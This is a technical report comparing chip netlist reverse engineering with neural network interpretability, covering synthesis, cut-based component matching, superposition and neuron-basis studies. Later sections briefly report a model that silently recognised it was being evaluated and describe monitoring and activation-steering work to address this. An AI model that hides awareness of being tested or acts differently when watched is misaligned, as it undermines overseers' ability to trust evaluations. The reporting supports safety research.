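# Gate-level netlist reverse engineering as an analogy for neural network interpretability

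## Netlists, neural networks and the vocabulary of both

Gate-level netlist reverse engineering recovers a readable design from a list of a digital chip's logic gates and the wires that join them. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a trained neural network does by working out what its internal parts compute. In both fields, the analyst starts with a complete but nearly unreadable description of a machine and wants a shorter one that a person can follow.

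The more familiar comparison for interpretability is software decompilation, the recovery of source code from a compiled program. Netlist reverse engineering may be a closer match, but even if the two tasks are similar, a method that works on a netlist may not work on a neural network. Most of the vocabulary needed to discuss both the similarity and the methods can be introduced with a very small circuit.

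### A 2-bit adder, from description to gates

A digital circuit computes with wires that carry 0 or 1. A logic gate is a component whose output is a fixed function of its inputs. An AND gate outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and an XOR gate when exactly one is. A flip-flop stores one bit from one clock cycle to the next. Several flip-flops that together hold one value form a register.

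Engineers seldom place gates by hand. They write a description in a language such as Verilog and leave the gates to a program. This is a complete design that adds two 2-bit numbers and stores the result:

```verilog
module add_reg (input clk, input [1:0] a, input [1:0] b,
                output reg [2:0] y);
  always @(posedge clk)
    y <= a + b;
endmodule
```

The inputs `a` and `b` each range from 0 to 3, so their sum needs three bits. `y` takes the value of the sum at every rising edge of the clock.

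Synthesis automatically translates a hardware description into an optimised netlist, which is a list of logic gates and storage elements and the wires that join them. *A primer on digital circuit synthesis*, a chapter in the manual of the open-source synthesis tool Yosys, uses a statement that adds `a` and `b` to show how hardware differs from a program. In simulation, the statement runs once per clock edge, whereas the synthesised circuit contains an adder that computes `a + b` all the time and flip-flops that sample its output.

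The tool gets there in stages. At first it produces one cell marked as an adder and one 3-bit register. YosysHQ's *Synthesis starter*, a walkthrough by the company that maintains Yosys, calls this stage the coarse-grain representation: the cells still operate on whole words, a word being a group of bits that the circuit treats as one value, and the design still looks recognisable. Then the tool replaces the adder with single-bit gates, which do what a person does in column addition. The lowest bits give a sum bit and perhaps a carry, and the next column adds its own two bits and the carry. Once somebody has removed the names and shuffled the lines, the whole design looks like this (the clock wire, which reaches all three flip-flops, is not shown):

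```
w9  = AND(w1, w3)        w14 = FF(w11)
w6  = XOR(w1, w3)        w7  = XOR(w4, w2)
w12 = FF(w7)             w13 = FF(w8)
w5  = AND(w4, w2)        w10 = AND(w6, w5)
w11 = OR(w9, w10)        w8  = XOR(w6, w5)
```

`w4` and `w1` are the low and high bits of `a`, and `w2` and `w3` are the low and high bits of `b`. When the circuit adds 3 and 1, `w4`, `w1` and `w2` are 1 and `w3` is 0. The low column gives sum 0 (`w7`) and carry 1 (`w5`). The high column gives sum 0 (`w8`) and carry 1 (`w11`), so the register receives binary 100, which is 4.

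A netlist can be harder to read than this one, because a manufacturer's library may have no XOR gate. YosysHQ's *Mapping to cell libraries* maps a 2-bit counter to a demonstration library with little more than inverters, NAND and NOR gates (AND and OR with the output flipped) and flip-flops. With that library, the textbook construction replaces the adder's seven gates with thirteen NANDs and an inverter, so the netlist no longer contains the XOR gates that suggest addition.

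The flat list omits the names `a`, `b` and `y`, and no longer marks which seven lines form an adder and which three form a register. If a chip used forty copies of `add_reg`, the list would hold 280 gates and 120 flip-flops, with nothing to mark where each copy ends or to show that the same module was repeated. The grouping of bits into words is also lost, and even analyzing the list cannot recover it. Swapping `w1` and `w3` leaves the circuit unchanged, so there is no way to tell from the circuit whether `w4` belongs with `w1` or `w3`. In a real chip, the surrounding logic would usually help.

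Reverse engineers call a netlist flattened when its module boundaries, hierarchy and names have been removed. A synthesis tool's flattening command dissolves each module into its parent, which allows optimisations that blur the old boundaries, but it keeps names, using the block's name as a prefix. In YosysHQ's example, the output `addr` of a block called `fifo_reader` becomes `fifo_reader.addr`. A netlist read off a chip has no such labels. In *Hardware Reverse Engineering*, Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues (2019) assume that the analyst does not know the gate and signal names, the module hierarchy or the options the designer gave the synthesis tool.

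The netlist preserves every wire and the exact function of every gate. An analyst can therefore simulate the circuit on any input, or treat it as a graph with gates as nodes and connections as edges. HAL, the open-source analysis tool that Wallat, Albartus and colleagues released in *Highway to HAL* (2019), stores netlists this way. The analyst can also trace any wire back to flip-flops or chip inputs to find its fan-in cone, which is all the gates and inputs that can affect it. In the adder, the cone behind `w12` holds one gate and two inputs, the cone behind `w13` holds three gates and all four inputs, and the cone behind `w14` holds five gates. The last two cones overlap in `w5` and `w6`.

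Because the function is exact, a guess about it can also be proved. Equivalence checking proves that two circuits give the same output on every input, so it can confirm that the ten lines above are equivalent to `y <= a + b`. It cannot establish that the designer wrote `y <= a + b`. *RTLREX* (2026), a framework that uses language models to recover high-level descriptions, starts from this ambiguity, that one gate-level function has many equivalent descriptions, including an algebraic expression and a table of cases.

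### Where netlists come from, and who wants them

To get a netlist from a finished chip, analysts dissolve or mill away the package, strip the chip layer by layer, and image each layer with an electron microscope. Software then stitches the images together, recognises the cells and traces the wires between them. The procedure usually destroys the chip, and the resulting netlist contains errors. In *SoK*, a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) object that almost all algorithms for the next stage assume an error-free netlist.

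A second source is the field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that takes its logic from a configuration file called the bitstream. Most FPGAs lose this file when the power goes off and reload it from external memory, where an analyst can copy it. The analyst must then break any encryption and decode the vendor's proprietary format. A foundry can skip these steps because it already has the layout.

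People analyse netlists to find hardware Trojans (malicious logic added to a design), to detect counterfeits and copied designs, and to look for vulnerabilities. Others use the same skills to steal designs or plant Trojans. Fyrbiak and colleagues assume that reverse engineering a chip always succeeds given enough resources, and treat the amount needed as the open question. Interpretability researchers have no assurance that enough resources would let them reverse engineer a neural network.

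### From a sea of gates to an explanation

A chip may hold billions of transistors, and researchers often call its netlist a "sea of gates". Karadağ and colleagues divide netlist analysis into four steps.

*Partitioning* sorts the gates into groups. A group may be a whole functional core, a single register or arithmetic unit, or one side of the divide between datapath and control. The datapath computes on words, and control decides which operation happens when. Partitioning the adder would put the three flip-flops in one group and the seven gates in another.

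*Module identification* works out what each group does, often by comparing it with a library of known parts. A module is a group of gates (or, later in this report, neurons) that together do one identifiable job. Repetition makes modules easier to identify. For example, a 32-bit adder repeats nearly the same small one-output function, called a bitslice, for each bit.

*Algorithmic recovery* combines the modules with the control logic to describe what the chip computes over many clock cycles. It might show, for instance, that an adder and a register step through the addresses of a memory. *Sensemaking* interprets that algorithm in the setting where the chip operates, to determine what it is for and whether it ought to be there. The only method in the literature for this step is manual analysis by experts.

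The steps are listed in this order for convenience. *CRESS* (2026), a framework for rating attack scenarios in hardware reverse engineering, describes the work as exploratory and dependent on the target, and lists the methods in no particular order. Partitioning and module identification often happen together, because finding that a group of gates is an adder is good evidence that the partition was right.

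Most research has gone into the first two steps. *A Review of IC Logical Reverse Engineering Techniques* (Xu, Daudt Franck and Pagliarini, 2026) traces how methods moved from manual evaluation through graph theory to machine learning. Karadağ and colleagues still found end-to-end automation elusive, though that judgement is now partly out of date. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, November 2026) describes a method that gives groups of fan-in cones to language-model agents and uses a formal tool to check every rewrite. The netlists contained only basic gates and flip-flops, with all names hidden. The method produced compact descriptions, each proven equivalent to its netlist, for 17 of 21 pairings of a model with a design, compared with 6 when a model received the whole netlist at once. The largest success, with an earlier version of the method,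 had 20,794 gates, which is small for a chip. Someone still has to interpret the hardware description that the method produces.

### A neural network at the same level of detail

A neural network also consists of simple units and connections. A unit, or neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative totals with zero:

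$$h = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The numbers $w$ are the weights. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the network runs. The output $h$ is the neuron's activation, and it changes with the input, as the value on a wire does. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as input.

Neurons can imitate gates. If $a_0$ and $b_0$ are 0 or 1, then $\max(0, a_0 + b_0 - 1)$ is their AND, which is the carry from the adder's low column. But a network doesn't have to work this way. The single weighted sum $2a_1 + a_0 + 2b_1 + b_0$ gives the right answer as one number from 0 to 6, without a carry. Trained networks can use stranger methods. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes a small network that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) using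 a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. An engineer looking for an adder in a netlist knows roughly what adders look like, while a researcher studying a trained network may not know what form its method will take.

That small network was a transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one long list of numbers, a vector, for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Layers add to it instead of replacing it. With some rescaling steps left out, a typical layer turns the vectors $x$ into $x''$ as follows:

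$$x' = x + \sum_i \mathrm{head}_i(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x')$$

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a block of ordinary neurons. Every component reads the running total of what all earlier components wrote and adds its own contribution to it.

The attention heads in the first sum move information between positions. From the residual stream a head computes three smaller vectors for each position: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ sets how much position $i$ takes from position $j$:

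$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and in a language model $j$ and $m$ range only over position $i$ and earlier positions. The head averages the values $v_j$, weighted by these proportions, multiplies the result by another weight matrix and adds it to the residual stream at position $i$. The positions that exchange information therefore depend on the text, whereas a wire in a netlist always joins the same points. The hardware part most like an attention head is the multiplexer, which passes on one of several inputs, selected by a control signal.

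The analyst of a neural network can read every weight and activation directly, without a microscope or imaging errors. The parts are also labelled, for example "layer 12, head 3", so the description has a hierarchy that a flat, stripped netlist lacks. But the labelled parts are poor units of explanation. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several kinds of thing, and that attention heads are no better as units.

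Researchers look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. The more strongly the property is present, the further the activation vector extends in that direction. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in several. Three features can share two neurons if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. Along the first feature's direction, that feature at full strength measures 1 and either of the others measures −½, which a cut-off at zero removes. When the first two occur together, however, each measures only ½, so the scheme works well when features seldom coincide. A wire in a netlist carries one bit at a time and cannot be shared in this way, although a chip may send different data through the same adder in different clock cycles.

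"Circuit" is an awkward word here because hardware engineers use it for any assembly of gates, while in interpretability it means a subset of a neural network's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour, such as completing a repeated phrase.

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: decompose it into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. The first corresponds to partitioning and the second mostly to module identification. The hardware survey has no separate step for the third and places formal verification within module identification. Sharkey and colleagues consider a network understood when knowledge of its mechanisms can be used to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal. They do not require a full description with a proof of equivalence. Interpretability researchers also usually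 lack a ground truth, an independently known correct answer against which to score a recovered structure, because nobody wrote source code for a language model of the kind a chip's designer once had.

The table pairs terms from the two fields. It marks a pair as loose where the neural network counterpart differs from what a hardware method relies on.

| Netlist | Neural network | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
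| Gate-level netlist | Architecture plus trained weights | Close | Each fully specifies the computation |
| Value on a wire | Activation | Close | Both change with the input, but one is a bit and the other a real number |
| Gate | Neuron | Loose | A gate has one of a few known functions; a neuron has its own weights and may serve several features |
| Wire | Weight | Loose | A wire is present or absent; a weight has a strength and a sign |
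| Flip-flop | State carried from step to step in a recurrent network | Loose | One pass through a transformer has no clocked storage |
| Fan-in cone | Everything upstream of an activation | Loose | Few weights are exactly zero, so the cone takes in nearly all earlier neurons |
| Word | Feature | Loose | A word is a set of separate wires; features can overlap on the same neurons |
| Bus (wires shared by several modules) | Residual stream | Loose | Modules normally take turns on a bus; contributions to the stream add up |
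| Multiplexer | Attention head | Loose | A multiplexer selects one input; a head blends many |
| Module | Circuit in a network | Loose | Designers draw modules; researchers define a circuit by a behaviour they chose to study |
| Synthesis | Training | Loose | Synthesis translates a written design; training has none to translate |
| Partitioning | Decomposition | Close as a task | Whether the same methods work is a separate question |
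| Equivalence checking | Testing a description on inputs | Loose | The first covers every input, the second only those tried |

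## The case for netlists over compiled programs as the comparison

Interpretability researchers have compared their work to software reverse engineering for almost as long as the field has had a name. *Mechanistic?* (2024), a history of the term "mechanistic interpretability", credits Chris Olah with coining it and traces its first explicit definition to a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues. Elhage and colleagues wanted to work out a transformer's computations much as a programmer might turn a complicated binary back into readable source code. A binary is the file of machine instructions that a compiler makes from source code.

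### The software comparison

Olah set out the comparison in detail in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022). The first two columns below give his pairs, and the third adds the closest counterpart in a netlist.

| Compiled program | Neural network | Netlist |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Parameters | List of gates and wires |
| Processor or interpreter | Architecture | None, because the gates are themselves the machine |
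| Memory | Activations | Values on wires and in flip-flops |
| Variable | Neuron or feature direction | Word |

Olah takes the analogy seriously because it suggests a way to understand a network without checking every possible input. A function of 100 binary inputs has about 10³⁰ cases, too many for anyone to examine. Reverse engineers still understand programs with far more inputs, because code describes behaviour in much less space than a list of cases. A network's parameters are also a finite description of its behaviour, and could be used in the same way if people can learn to read them.

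A reverse engineer has to divide the computer's memory into variables and work out what each one represents, because a statement like `y = x + 5` means little to a person who doesn't know what `x` and `y` stand for. Olah thinks that interpretability researchers have to do the same with activations. He had made this point in slides from 2020, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, which show a program whose variables have names like `is_dog` and `is_wheel` but whose definitions are all question marks. The weights make sense only after the neurons do, so he ranks finding features above finding modules. A program written as one giant function would be hard to understand, but he finds the thought of a program without coherent variables "terrifying".

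*Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* consists of notes that Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher now at Google DeepMind, took during a call with Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering software and hardware. Yona told him that reverse engineers rarely aim to turn a whole program back into source code, as Nanda had pictured, and that doing so is extremely hard. Program files can run to hundreds of megabytes, so an expert tries to translate as few instructions as possible, starting from guesses about what the programmer probably wrote. Experts also look for motifs, which are patterns that occur only in particular contexts. For example, floating-point multiplication is unusual in most code, so a block full of it that handles image files is probably decompressing them.

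The notes also record a "big disanalogy". Software usually represents its inputs in standard ways that are easy to find, whereas finding a neural network's representations takes a lot of work.

### An argument for netlists

That difference is a reason to look at hardware, where the representations have also gone missing. No published work seems to argue that netlists are a better comparison than binaries. Even the call with Yona touched on hardware mainly as something to attack while it runs, for instance by giving a processor too little power to read the stored password. But the hardware and interpretability literatures between them supply the parts of an argument:

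1. A neural network, like a netlist, is a fixed graph of simple elements, with no stream of instructions.
2. In both, the analyst must first find out which elements form a unit. A person who opens a binary gets instructions from a disassembler, and usually the boundaries of functions as well.
3. Algorithms that group gates should therefore resemble methods for finding circuits and modules in networks more than a decompiler's steps do.

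Addition shows what a disassembler provides. The 2-bit adder took seven gates, with nothing to mark them as a group. For an ARM processor, the kind in most phones, a compiler would typically turn a function that returns the sum of two 32-bit numbers into two instructions:

```
add w0, w0, w1
ret
```

A disassembler, which translates machine code into this notation, recovers the operation, the width of the numbers and the point where the function returns. Calls to the function normally contain its address, so its boundary can survive even after every name is deleted. A decompiler then rebuilds loops and conditions from the jumps, works out which registers and memory locations hold the same variable, infers types and prints something like C. All of this depends on instructions whose meaning the processor's manual defines.

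### A fixed graph without instructions

A trained network has no program counter to track the next instruction. Olah's table works around this by treating the architecture as an exotic virtual machine and the parameters as the program it runs. An FPGA is a closer match, because its bitstream configures a general-purpose chip without containing any instructions, much as a network's parameters configure its architecture.

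Attention is harder to fit into the netlist comparison. A head computes from the text which position to read, which looks like a program loading data from an address it has just computed. If one position out of 1,000 has a score 10 higher than every other, the attention formula gives it about 96% of the weight or more, so the head comes close to reading a single location.

A netlist can do this too. In a four-entry memory with two address bits, permanent wires run from all four entries towards the output, and the address bits select which entry reaches it. Some chips look up entries by content, as attention does. One can therefore draw an attention head as fixed connections from each position to itself and every later one, with the attention scores as control signals. The drawing is accurate but not very informative, because it includes every connection the head could use on any text.

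Text generation resembles a clocked circuit as well as a program, since both can run in a loop. The model produces a token, adds it to the text and runs again. In a clocked circuit, the same gates compute in every cycle from the values held in the flip-flops. The text so far plays the role of those stored values, except that it grows with each token, while a chip's storage is fixed in size.

The residual stream raises a different problem, since every component writes to it, whereas an ordinary wire carries the output of one gate. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe what a single neuron writes: its activation times one fixed vector. Call the activation $h_i$ and the vector $u_i$, and suppose that a later neuron reads the stream by multiplying it with its own weight vector $r_j$. Ignoring the rescaling steps, the direct contribution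 of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ is

$$h_i\,(u_i \cdot r_j).$$

The product $u_i \cdot r_j$ never changes, so it acts as a private wire between the two neurons, and an analyst can calculate it for every pair. But signals can leak between these wires. If one neuron writes along (1, 0), another writes along (0.6, 0.8), and a third reads along (1, 0), the third receives the first signal at full strength and the second at 0.6 of its strength, whether or not the second signal is useful there. In this respect, the stream is at least as much like a program's shared memory as like wiring.

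So the network is a fixed graph, although a less revealing one than a netlist. A processor is itself a netlist. The 20,794-gate design that Efe and colleagues recovered was a subset of Intel's 80386 processor, and a perfect description of a processor's gates doesn't explain the software it runs. A language model that follows instructions in a prompt may pose the same difficulty. An analyst could map every weight and still have to explain what the model does with a particular prompt.

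### Finding the units

Advocates of the software comparison provide some of the best evidence that it fails when it comes to identifying units. Olah's version requires the reverse engineer to divide memory into variables, but he grants that the division is often obvious, partly because most bytes represent a single thing. Yona's remark about standard representations supports the same conclusion. In hardware, most of the effort goes into grouping gates into units. Azriel, Speith and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods in IC Reverse Engineering*, describe extracting a netlist from a chip as fairly well understood. The second step, which they call specification discovery, starts from gates that have not yet been grouped.

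How an analyst divides a netlist can determine whether the rest of the analysis works. Efe and colleagues tried five ways of dividing netlists before giving the pieces to language models. Ordinary graph partitioning and cutting the netlist at its registers both produced small pieces, but neither led to recovery. The models succeeded only when each piece held all the logic that sets the next value of a group of related registers.

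One could still object that the two tasks don't match, because a hardware analyst at least knows what the elements are. In another test, Efe and colleagues hid the functions of some cells, for example by labelling an AND gate as OR, and their method could no longer prove that it had recovered the original design. The method still worked when they restructured the netlist without changing its behaviour. Compiled programs also have known elements, since machine instructions have exact definitions, and a programmer can sometimes confirm a decompiled function by recompiling it and comparing the bytes.

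A neuron also has an exact formula, but it may be the wrong unit to analyze. If a network stores features as directions spread over many neurons, an analyst has to find those directions before grouping them. The analyst can't do this by checking every candidate, as one could with the 255 possible groups of eight wires, because the activation space of even eight neurons has infinitely many directions.

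The best reply is that neurons may be better elements than researchers had thought. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field had misread its classic examples of superposition. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job and only 2–4% remain unexplained. He offers this as a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on what counts as one job.

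More systematic evidence came the next month in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied another Qwen model, a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few blocks of neurons and skips the others. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the expert neurons on each pass raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons. Using only a description, a second model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.

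Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John. It adds the token "John" in both cases, so its output is consistent even though its inputs seem unrelated. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it more reasonable to treat $u_i \cdot r_j$ as a wire even between distant layers.

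Not everyone is persuaded by Cammarata's essay, which Chris Potts of Stanford called little more than a hunch, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the top models' inner workings. Scale is also a problem. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

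These results don't make neurons equivalent to gates, because a neuron with a short description still responds to thousands of weighted inputs, and its role may depend on the context. But they do affect the choice of comparison. If Cammarata is right, the netlist comparison gets stronger, because the elements would be given and the main remaining task would be to group them. If he is wrong, researchers must first solve Olah's problem of dividing up memory, which is harder for neural networks than for either software or hardware.

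### Static and dynamic analysis

Reverse engineers distinguish static analysis, which examines a program without running it, from dynamic analysis, which watches it run. Yona's example is a copy of Photoshop that demands a serial number. A wrong number opens a warning box, so the analyst sets a breakpoint, an instruction to pause the program, at every place in the code that can open such a box. The breakpoint that triggers shows which place opened it, and the list of functions running at that moment leads back to the code that checks the number. Nanda saw the same distinction in his own field, between analysing the weights and analysing the model on various inputs.

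Hardware analysts also use both static analysis, such as tracing a fan-in cone, and dynamic analysis, such as simulating the circuit. If a cone is small, simulation can show exactly what it computes. The 2-bit adder has only 16 input combinations, so simulating all of them shows that it adds. A language model has far too many possible inputs for this.

Interpretability research nevertheless depends heavily on running the model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't mention this in its output. Each description covers one activation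 on one input, much like a value that a programmer inspects at a breakpoint.

Purely static work is less common. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) gives a language model another network's weights as text but no way to run that network, and compares the task to reading a program. The netlist algorithms that group gates by their connections are also static, which is a problem for the argument that similar tasks call for similar methods.

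### From similar tasks to similar algorithms

Static grouping works on netlists because most gates have no direct connection to one another. Efe and colleagues reduced their designs to gates with at most two inputs, so the 80386 subset had at most 41,588 connections into its gates. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, by inneratom-ai's figures. The residual stream links nearly every neuron to nearly every neuron in later layers, making more than 800 billion pairs. An algorithm that looks for gaps between groups of gates would find hardly any among these neurons. Fan-in cones would also be of little use, because a neuron's cone would include nearly every neuron in earlier layers.

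One could make the graph sparser by dropping weak activations, as Tigges and colleagues did. But they chose which activations to drop separately on each pass, so each sparse graph describes how the model processed one text. Grouping its nodes might explain that computation without showing a module that persists across texts.

The argument for netlists can still hold despite this, because it claims only that they are a better comparison than compiled programs. A neural network has no instructions, jumps or calls for decompiler passes to work on, but it does have a graph, which a grouping algorithm needs, even if that graph is densely connected. It is therefore reasonable to try netlist algorithms one at a time, without assuming they will work.

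The software comparison is still useful for strategy. Nanda took a plan for studying a behaviour from the call with Yona: train the simplest model that shows the behaviour, work out the mechanism there, extract its characteristic pattern and scan the real network for that pattern. Hardware analysts do something very similar when they compare groups of gates with a library of known parts, so the two comparisons lead to the same method here.

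### How much of the machine to recover

The argument for netlists assumes that interpretability researchers want to map a network's parts. Some of the largest teams now want this less than they did. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that it could solve and measure directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey reported a similar change at Anthropic. The Anthropic team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. This has proven difficult, and the team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misaligned reasoning that they don't put into words.

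This resembles Yona's advice that full decompilation is a waste of time, but the reasons differ. A software analyst skips most of a program to save effort, and can go back to any skipped instruction because each has an exact meaning. Anthropic's team tried for the complete account first, and an interpretability researcher who turns to a neglected part of a network may not understand it. Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to difficulty, namely that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down and that recent cases of misbehaviour need investigating.

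Partial understanding can be enough when the question is narrow. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how Anthropic's researchers dealt with a Claude model that noticed when it was being tested. Without needing a map of the model's circuits, they took the difference between its activations on prompts about a test and on prompts about a real user, and subtracted that difference while the model ran. The model then seemed to stop treating the evaluation as a test.

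Checking a chip for hardware Trojans requires a more complete analysis than breaking into a program, which takes only one flaw. The analyst wants to know that the chip contains no Trojans, and one could be among the gates left unexplained. Interpretability researchers once had a similar ambition to reverse engineer a model completely and so be sure that it contained no deception, but Nanda now considers that ambition too narrow.

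## Matching pieces of a circuit against known components

Most chips reuse the same few parts, such as adders, multiplexers and counters. An analyst with a library of these parts can search a netlist for them by comparing either how the gates connect or what they compute.

### Wiring and function

Structural matching searches a circuit for a copy of a known component's wiring. This is a subgraph isomorphism problem, in which a program tries to pair every node of a small graph with a node of a large one so that the types agree and each connection in the small graph has a counterpart. Azriel and colleagues describe SubGemini, an early program that finds logic gates in a list of transistors this way. It labels each transistor by its type and each wire by its number of connections, then uses the labels to narrow the search. No known algorithm solves every case of the problem quickly, but logic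 circuits have enough structure to make the search practical.

The difficulty is that one function can have many wirings. A full adder adds three bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and produces a sum bit and a carry. The carry is 1 when at least two of the three bits are 1. Writing AND as multiplication, OR as +, XOR as ⊕ and NOT as a bar, a synthesis tool could build the carry in any of these ways:

$$ab + bc + ca \qquad\quad ab + c(a \oplus b) \qquad\quad \overline{\;\overline{ab}\cdot\overline{c(a\oplus b)}\;}$$

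A structural template for $ab + bc + ca$ misses the other two formulas, and Azriel and colleagues note that even a slight deviation in the design makes this kind of matching fail. Functional matching ignores the gates and compares truth tables. All three formulas have the same truth table, with outputs 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 as $abc$ runs from 000 to 111.

Functional matching is more sensitive to errors, since one misread gate usually changes the truth table. For imperfect netlists, Azriel and colleagues describe a method that scores how similar two graphs are instead of requiring an exact match. It gave promising results on circuits of a few thousand gates, but a person still has to check the candidates it produces.

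People first did this matching by hand. In 1999 Mark Hansen, Hakan Yalcin and John Hayes published a reverse engineering of the ISCAS-85 circuits, popular benchmarks that existed only as lists of gates. According to Azriel and colleagues, the three looked for standard parts from manufacturers' databooks, searched for more copies of each block they identified, and traced shared control signals and buses outwards from the known parts. They also used the original wire names. The results, in the University of Michigan's *ISCAS High-Level Models*, divide each netlist into standard blocks with known functions. The databook method suited circuits of 1985 but does not work on netlists produced by synthesis tools. Searching for repeated blocks still works on those netlists, and it became the basis of an automatic method.

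### From six-wire cuts to an adder

Before a program can compare truth tables, it has to decide which gates to include. Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues (2013), in *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses*, try every small boundary by enumerating cuts. A cut of a gate is a set of wires behind it whose values determine the gate's output. To list a gate's cuts, the program takes one cut from each of the gate's inputs, merges them, and keeps the result if it has six wires or fewer.

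The 2-bit adder from the start of this report is small enough to do by hand. The carry out of its high column is `w11 = OR(w9, w10)`, where `w9 = AND(w1, w3)`, `w10 = AND(w6, w5)`, `w6 = XOR(w1, w3)` and `w5 = AND(w4, w2)`. Apart from `w11` itself and cuts that include a redundant wire, there are six:

| Cut | `w11` as a function of the cut |
|---|---|
| `w9`, `w10` | w9 + w10 |
| `w9`, `w6`, `w5` | w9 + w6·w5 |
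| `w1`, `w3`, `w10` | w1·w3 + w10 |
| `w1`, `w3`, `w5` | w1·w3 + w3·w5 + w5·w1 |
| `w9`, `w6`, `w4`, `w2` | w9 + w6·w4·w2 |
| `w1`, `w3`, `w4`, `w2` | w1·w3 + (w1 + w3)·w4·w2 |

In the circuits that Subramanyan and colleagues tested, each gate had 15 to 35 cuts on average. Allowing more than six wires per cut would have raised that number sharply, and most common bitslices have fewer than six inputs anyway.

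Next, the program groups cuts that compute the same function on differently named wires. For example, w9 + w6·w5 and w1·w3 + w10 both OR one wire with the AND of two others. A simple way to detect this is to write out each cut's truth table for every order of its inputs and keep the table that gives the smallest binary number. Six inputs have 720 orders and a table of 64 rows, so a computer can do this easily. Matching can also ignore whether inputs and outputs are inverted, which reduces the 65,536 possible functions of four inputs to 222 classes.

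The program then compares each class with a library of bitslices. The cut `w1`, `w3`, `w5` matches the full-adder carry, $ab + bc + ca$, although the netlist builds the carry with an XOR gate and the library formula doesn't use one. The sum bit `w8` matches $a \oplus b \oplus c$ on the same three wires.

A match alone doesn't show that a piece of the circuit is a carry, because chips that keep three copies of a value for safety take a majority vote among them, and the voter computes the same function. The connections between matches distinguish the two. In the adder, `w5`, one input of the high column's carry, is the carry out of the low column. In a 32-bit adder of this design, 31 carry functions form a line, and the output of each is one of the next one's three inputs. The program joins such a line into one multi-bit adder. The line also gives the order of the columns, with `w4` and `w2`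 lowest and `w1` and `w3` next.

A one-bit multiplexer computes $sa + \bar{s}b$, where $s$ is the select wire. A word-wide multiplexer repeats this function for each bit. The bits share $s$ but don't pass signals to each other, so the program groups the matches with the same select wire. In a floating-point unit, it found 140 multiplexers and 59 decoders (circuits that turn on one of several outputs) by grouping matches that share signals, and 37 adders or subtractors and 10 parity trees by following signals passed from one match to another.

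Functional matching depends on the netlist containing the right wires. If synthesis optimised the 2-bit adder so that no wire carried `w5`, the cut `w1`, `w3`, `w5` would not exist, and the program would have only the four-input function in the table's last row. *BoolE* (Yin, Song and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by applying rewriting rules to the netlist and keeping all the equivalent versions, so that a full adder can reappear in one of them. BoolE found 3.53 times as many exact full adders in one type of multiplier, and 3.01 times as many in another, as ABC, a standard logic tool that matches by function. Other researchers train neural networks to recognise the parts.

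### How much of a chip the method recognised

Cut matching is one of about ten algorithms that Subramanyan and colleagues tested. Several of the others use the connections to find likely components, then check their logic. In a binary counter, for instance, a bit flips only when all the lower bits are 1, so each bit's flip-flop must receive signals from the flip-flops of all the lower bits. The program searches for flip-flops connected this way, then uses a logic solver to confirm that they count. It can also match whole modules, using quantified formulas to test whether some setting of the control wires makes a module behave like a known one.

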